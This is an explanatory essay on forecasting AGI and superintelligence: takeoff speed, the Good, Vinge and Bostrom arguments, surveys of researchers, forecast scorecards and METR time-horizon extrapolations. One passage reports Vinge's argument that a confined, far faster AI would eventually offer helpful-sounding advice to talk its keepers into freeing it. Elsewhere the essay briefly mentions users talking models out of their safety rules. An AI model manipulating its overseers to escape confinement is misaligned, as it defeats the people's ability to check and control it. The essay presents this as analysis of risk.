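# Why the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is hard to date, and whether it would come suddenly

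## What would it mean for superintelligence to arrive suddenly?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. It remains hypothetical, and no company has announced such a system. Its expected forerunner is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do about the full range of human mental work. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. A common fear is that superintelligence would follow abruptly, and that somebody would use it before anyone had checked it.

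Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's founding charter uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. Genewein and colleagues mean a system about as capable as the median person on most mental tasks. Forecasters who want a higher bar use the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions. One of them scores a model against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Because a model can be far above human level at one thing and far below it at another, the arrival of AGI may have no obvious date even in hindsight.

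A timeline is a forecast of how long it will take to reach a stated AI milestone, such as AGI. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, and its length depends partly on where one sets the start and end points. Genewein and colleagues set the end point very high. To count as superintelligence, a system would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and work perhaps ten times faster. A forecaster who measures takeoff from the median person's ability to that level will report a longer takeoff than one who measures from the top expert's ability to slightly above it, even if the two agree about every event in between.

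Most arguments for a short takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. AI models already contribute a little to this by writing code and producing training data for their successors. If each round came faster than the last, so that years of progress happened in months, the result would be an intelligence explosion. But the gains could also taper off quickly, and there is no historical precedent for judging which is more likely.

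As of December 2026, AI agents (models that carry out many-step work on a computer with little supervision) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Bun, a 500,000-line program that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI has also solved open problems in mathematics and computer science. It proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In early November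 an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a computer had checked the proof and that human experts had read and understood it. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios and reported that many employees no longer think their companies can release these models safely.

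### From Good to Bostrom

The expectation of runaway progress goes back to the early years of computing. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards an "essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject).

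The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. An "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that barely weakens the argument, because none of its steps depends on a date. The argument also doesn't specify how fast the machines would improve, so a round of redesign might take an afternoon or ten years.

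In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that closes in four years. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and that the human era might be over a month or two later, or even a day or two later. His argument for this speed was mainly an analogy. People solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected machines to outpace people by a similar margin. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't be used to estimate whether the change would take days or decades.

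The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the date and the speed as separate questions. In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know which. However long it took, he wrote, the step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, classified this step, or takeoff, by how long it lasts. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one, because he expected far more effort to go into improving AI once it reached human level, at first from people and later mostly from the AI itself, while further improvement would probably not get much harder.

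*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to that chapter of the book, lays out this reasoning step by step and disputes it. Part of Bostrom's case was that a new human-level machine could make quick gains by reading the internet or running on more hardware. A commenter in the discussion under the guide replied that developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Events have supported the reply about reading. Language models trained on vast amounts of internet text long before they could do a day's work, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that they will exhaust the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. This does not affect Bostrom's larger point, about AI taking over the work of improving AI.

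### How soon, how fast and how smooth

When AI reaches human level, how fast it improves after that and how smoothly it improves are separate questions. Bostrom's essay allowed for a date centuries away and a takeoff of weeks or even hours. Other people expect human-level AI soon and slow progress afterward. On what Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" view, superintelligence could still be a decade or more away even after AI takes over all AI research, because hardware, data or missing theoretical insights would hold progress back. Someone who holds this view can also believe that AGI is a year away. Sarma and colleagues also note that even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives during 2027, may be consistent with gradual progress.

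Speed and smoothness are easy to confuse. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, remarks that writers often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, and illustrates all four combinations: slow and smooth, fast and smooth, slow with jumps, and fast with jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong forum essay, defines a discontinuity as a sudden step in ability or in the rate at which ability grows. By this definition, a curve that follows a single rule all the way up is continuous, however steep it gets.

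An invented example makes the difference plain. Give an AI system a score for how much research it can do in a day, and let 8 be the score of a skilled human researcher. The system starts at 1 and follows the rule

score = 24 / (24 − t)

where t is the number of months since the start.

| Months since the start | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 (human level) |
| 22.5 | 16 |
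| 23.25 | 32 |
| 23.625 | 64 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The system needs 21 months to climb from a score of 1 to human level, then about eleven weeks to reach eight times human level. The curve has no jump, and anyone who knew the rule could have filled in the table on the first day. This is called hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate rises with the score. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. Taken literally, the rule gives an infinite score at month 24. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems some friction typically bends such a curve into an S shape well before then, though nobody knows where that would happen for AI research.

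Suppose a second system's score grows by 10 per cent a year, except for one week when a new training method doubles it from 4 to 8. This is a jump, since the same gain would otherwise have taken about seven years. Growth then returns to 10 per cent a year, and the system takes another 22 years to get from 8 to 64. By Bostrom's categories, its takeoff is slow despite the jump, while the smooth system's is moderate.

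Smooth progress also offers less protection than it seems to. An official who measured the first system once a year would record a 1 and then a 2, and the system would pass human level and go far beyond it before the third reading.

Whether progress is smooth or sudden also affects when human-level AI arrives. If AI speeds up AI research slightly before it reaches human level, and more as it improves, progress accelerates early. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that, other things being equal, this smooth path reaches human level sooner than one on which little happens until a sudden break. Anyone reassured by the absence of a jump should therefore expect less time to prepare before AGI arrives.

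Some writers measure takeoff by economic growth instead of by AI's ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation of a jump, calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown about 3 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would look like an upheaval to the people living through it.

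### Three claims in one fear

The popular picture of a sudden arrival combines three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: AI's ability rises abruptly, few people notice beforehand, and people put the system to use without checks. Vinge included a version of all three in a single scenario, with a runaway, researchers taken by surprise, and no workable way to confine the result.

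An abrupt rise in ability can be measured, but whether anyone notices it depends on who has the measurements and how often they take them. The jump in explosive power that came with the first atomic bombs is a standard example of abrupt technological change. The physicists who built the bombs had worked towards that jump for years, while almost everyone else knew nothing about it.

Steady progress can also surprise the public if it happens out of sight. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. The time between these stages varies widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within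 two months of its launch. Outsiders see least when laboratories make rapid progress and little of it reaches products. The unreleased models that Mills describes partly fit this case, since the public has heard of them but only insiders can watch them work.

Checks on a superintelligence depend on what people decide to do. A company could develop one openly over ten years and still put it to work untested because a rival was about to do the same. Vinge thought the competitive advantage of automation was so great that a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. A system might also pass human level overnight, surprising its makers, and then stay on an isolated computer while they examined it. Vinge doubted that such confinement would last. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with helpful-sounding advice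 that set it free. His objection is about whether a check would hold, which is a separate question from whether anyone would apply one.

Companies also use models themselves before, or instead of, releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. Such a model may be helping to build its successor before any customer has used it.

The three claims are logically separate, but an abrupt rise would make the other two more likely because it would leave less time for anyone to notice or act. Developers today often learn of a flaw after release, such as a way to talk a model out of its safety rules, and fix it in the next version. *Takeoff* points out that this routine requires time between versions, and that a takeoff lasting days might allow only one chance to get things right. Even a takeoff lasting months would strain the routine. In the invented example, if a ten-week safety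 test began when the system reached human level, the system would be more than four times as able by the time the results came in.

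## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

For more than seventy years, people have predicted when machines would think, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the predictions. The best-known early forecasts gave dates that were far too soon, but since about 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

In 1950 Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would convince about 30 per cent of its questioners, in a short typed conversation, that it was a person. No computer had done so by then. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in a single summer.

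People remember these forecasts, but they may give a false picture of what the field believed, because people who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to say so publicly than people who don't. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, their answers suggested that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving if the predictor gave odds. The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 34 of the 95 predictors, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already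 failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The paper's other main finding, that experts and non-experts give indistinguishable dates, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, and their 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority". As a result, some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of predictor, 54 per cent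 of those from researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are tiny, but they don't support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

The wide spread of predicted dates and the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead don't depend on who counts as an expert, so both findings still hold. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that if dates differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but the whole set could still be informative. The cluster is hard to interpret because some of the predicted dates haven't passed. Someone who said in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2027 to 2037, which can't be called a mistake yet.

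Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. People develop good judgement when they soon learn whether they were right, but a person who predicts human-level AI usually waits decades to find out. They also distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. They noted that mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which they later wrote with a third author, examined Dartmouth and four other cases in detail and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

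### Surveys of AI researchers

A collection of published predictions covers only people who chose to make their views public. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It reaches 50 per cent in 2116 for "full automation of labour",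 the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the 69-year gap. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain it either. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a particular job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to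 mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

A subtler change of wording also moved the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability at fixed distances, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 2047 date is therefore a blend of about 2040 and about 2057, and citing it as the year AI researchers expect leaves out the 2116 date from the occupations question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the whole range of answers and pooling the tasks and occupations questions into one forecast.

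A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that only about 15 per cent of the researchers approached had taken part, and that those unworried by AI may not have bothered to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because they could compare researchers by conference or country but had no record of non-respondents' opinions of AI.

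Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the main questions nearly the same.

| Survey year | 50 per cent date, all tasks | 50 per cent date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The large shift toward earlier dates came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Before that, researchers had if anything grown more cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The caution lasted longer on narrower questions. AI Impacts had asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016, and in the later rounds researchers gave later dates for 15 of them.

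The largest miss so far appears to be in the survey round that AI Impacts ran with researchers in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in the month the survey was published, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

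A median of 2054 allows for earlier dates, and one surprise can't prove a whole probability distribution wrong. But people who made later forecasts, with more evidence, also missed. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the mathematical advances, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

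### Forecasting panels and tournaments

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asks for probabilities of specific events by specific dates so that the forecasts can be scored later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large forecasting exercise on AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and that both clearly beat a comparison group of educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.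 They overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain their caution about AI.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), puts new questions to the same people in repeated waves. It has 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* (Bazir) put the figure for 2030 at 20 per cent. These experts were more hopeful than the researchers of December 2024, but their question was easier to satisfy because AI only had to help substantially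 with a solution. Murphy and colleagues also noted that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence.

A survey wave that opened on 20 April 2026 asked about AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 80 per cent. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR, which measures time horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd counts the three-hour mark as passed in April, whereas the panel had expected roughly that level in December.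 The panel's longer-range forecasts have yet to be tested. The median superforecaster expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

For its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid" course of AI progress up to 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of their colleagues would later choose it as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after criticism, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be slower and still expect about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

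### Two scorecards for 2025 and 2026

Two sets of forecasters have graded their own predictions. Todd's October 2026 scorecard covers Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP panellist and those of other groups. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario, which they had helped write. The table's first five rows come from Todd and the last three from Lifland and Kokotajlo. Revenue is the current rate scaled up to a full year.

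| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
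| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The same test | Forecasters in a 2025 survey: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI's market value | *AI 2027*: $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was bolder than most, but AI still came close to its 2030 figure more than three years early. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. Todd also expected test scores to rise by the same number of points in each period. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10 per cent after another year and a half,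 while doubling every six months gives 32 per cent. Real scores rose more like the doubling.

The scorecard is limited because Todd chose what to include and has a public position to defend, and three of the five formal forecasts it scores landed inside the range Todd had given. Some forecasts also overestimated progress. Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability judged its effect on the economy correctly, which suggests that test scores are a poor guide to how fast the economy will change.

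Unlike the panels, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of events with each measurable prediction, where 100 per cent means that events kept up with the scenario and 50 per cent means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, and in July they raised it to about 75 per cent in a preliminary update. The scenario moves from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it somewhat later, because they think growth in compute and staff will slow.

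The overall figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative. The time-horizon result depends on which of their curves is used. Progress was slightly faster than in a central run of their April 2025 model, but only 66 per cent as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. They also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had assumed in the scenario. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's opening months, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start.

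Company leaders were more accurate in Todd's comparison than their reputation suggests. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous and hand-picked list, uses a stricter rule. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as misses. The hit was a forecast of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were forecasts by Geoffrey Hinton on the end of radiologists by 2021, by Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90 per cent of code, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI on agents joining the workforce in 2025.

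If forecasts are scored only as hits or misses, a claim that comes true up to a year late counts the same as one that is wrong by many years. Company leaders' claims tended to be late by no more than a year, by Todd's reckoning, while radiologists are still at work five years after Hinton's deadline. A year's delay may ruin an investment plan, but a forecast that comes true a year late is still a useful warning for someone deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous technology.

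### From test scores to superintelligence

Past errors are an unreliable guide to correcting today's forecasts. In 2022, the record showed that AI predictions tended to give dates that were too early. A forecaster who pushed every date back to correct for this would have become less accurate, because progress then came faster than forecasters expected. Moving the predicted arrival of superintelligence closer to correct for the past two years' errors may fail in the same way.

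The recent misses also provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses would. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons, and revenue all depend on the same models, which improved faster after 2024 than most people had assumed. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have missed on every measure. If the models had improved more slowly, the same forecaster might now have an excellent record, mostly through luck.

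Success at forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead also does not carry over to forecasting superintelligence. For a benchmark, forecasters can extrapolate from past scores on a fixed scale. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on whether progress speeds up once AI does most of the research, and nobody has past data on that. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. These estimates had barely changed from 10 and 50 per cent in 2016, despite seven years of rapid change in AI, and no event has yet tested them.

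Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since without them nobody can check whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive have a further problem. Until it arrives, the only forecasts that can be settled are those whose dates have passed, and all of these will have been wrong, whether AGI is one year away or a hundred.

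## Why do careful forecasters give such different dates?

Differing definitions account for only part of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Forecasters who publish their reasoning mostly follow the same procedure. They choose a milestone and a measure that rises as AI gets closer to it. They extend the measure's past trend to the level they think the milestone requires, then move the date earlier or later to allow for whatever the trend leaves out. Past data are consistent with a wide range of choices at every step, so two people who agree about all the measurements can still reach dates that are years apart.

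### Choosing a milestone and a measure

The choice of milestone alone can move a forecast date by years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones on the way to superintelligence. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything, would normally come later. Nobody knows how far apart these milestones would be. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three.

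Some timelines aren't about what AI can do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six endpoints people have in mind, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The oldest measure is compute, the computing power that goes into AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and used that estimate to predict AGI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

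Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one. Because better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute, Cotra combined progress in hardware and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. If a company doubles its hardware and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold. Cotra's median date was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimated the training requirement in the same way but added the effect of AI taking over AI research task by task, and it gave 2040.

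Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later looked back at Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, in a passage that a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario. He wrote that they had come close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times at the second. Newer data moves the dates from Davidson's model about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, with no change of method.

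Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off and that nobody knows how much revenue would mark AGI. It prefers to extrapolate test scores, above all METR's time horizon.

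### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

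As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR next fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon, defined the same way, is shorter because the agent has to be more reliable.

An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee who knows the project would need less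 time, so an eight-hour horizon falls well short of a day of that employee's work.

Long tasks are scarce because someone has to spend days doing each one to time it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. A few weeks later, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest recent pace.

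Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the test as nearly saturated. Strong models pass so many of the tasks that the few remaining ones can't distinguish between them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already seemed much too low. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

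METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This matters for forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher because such a system would need to choose good research questions as well as write code.

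*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down. That is about 1.2 doublings, or five to seven months of progress at the doubling times forecasters have lately used.

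Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that AI has hardly more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take them 2. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through models that crossed the easy stretch may overstate how fast they improved, and extending it would give dates that are too early. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time, as extrapolation requires.

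### From an hour and a half to a working year

Suppose a forecaster decides that an Automated Coder needs an 80 per cent horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so the horizon would have to grow 1,333-fold, which takes about 10.4 doublings. A target of three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take about 12 doublings.

The table shows how long this takes if the first doubling takes 4 months or 5.5 months, two values that AI Futures Project forecasters used in 2026. In the third column, the doubling time stays constant. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a figure chosen purely for illustration. All the dates count from 20 April 2026.

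| Horizon required | First doubling | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 4 months | 41.5 months (October 2029) | 27 months (July 2028) |
| Three working years | 4 months | 48 months (April 2030) | 29 months (September 2028) |
| One working year | 5.5 months | 57 months (January 2031) | 37 months (May 2029) |
| Three working years | 5.5 months | 66 months (October 2031) | 39 months (August 2029) |

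Assuming that the trend accelerates brings the four dates forward by 15 to 26 months and makes them depend less on the target. Raising the target from one year to three delays the date by six to nine months if the doubling time is constant, but by only two or three months if the trend accelerates.

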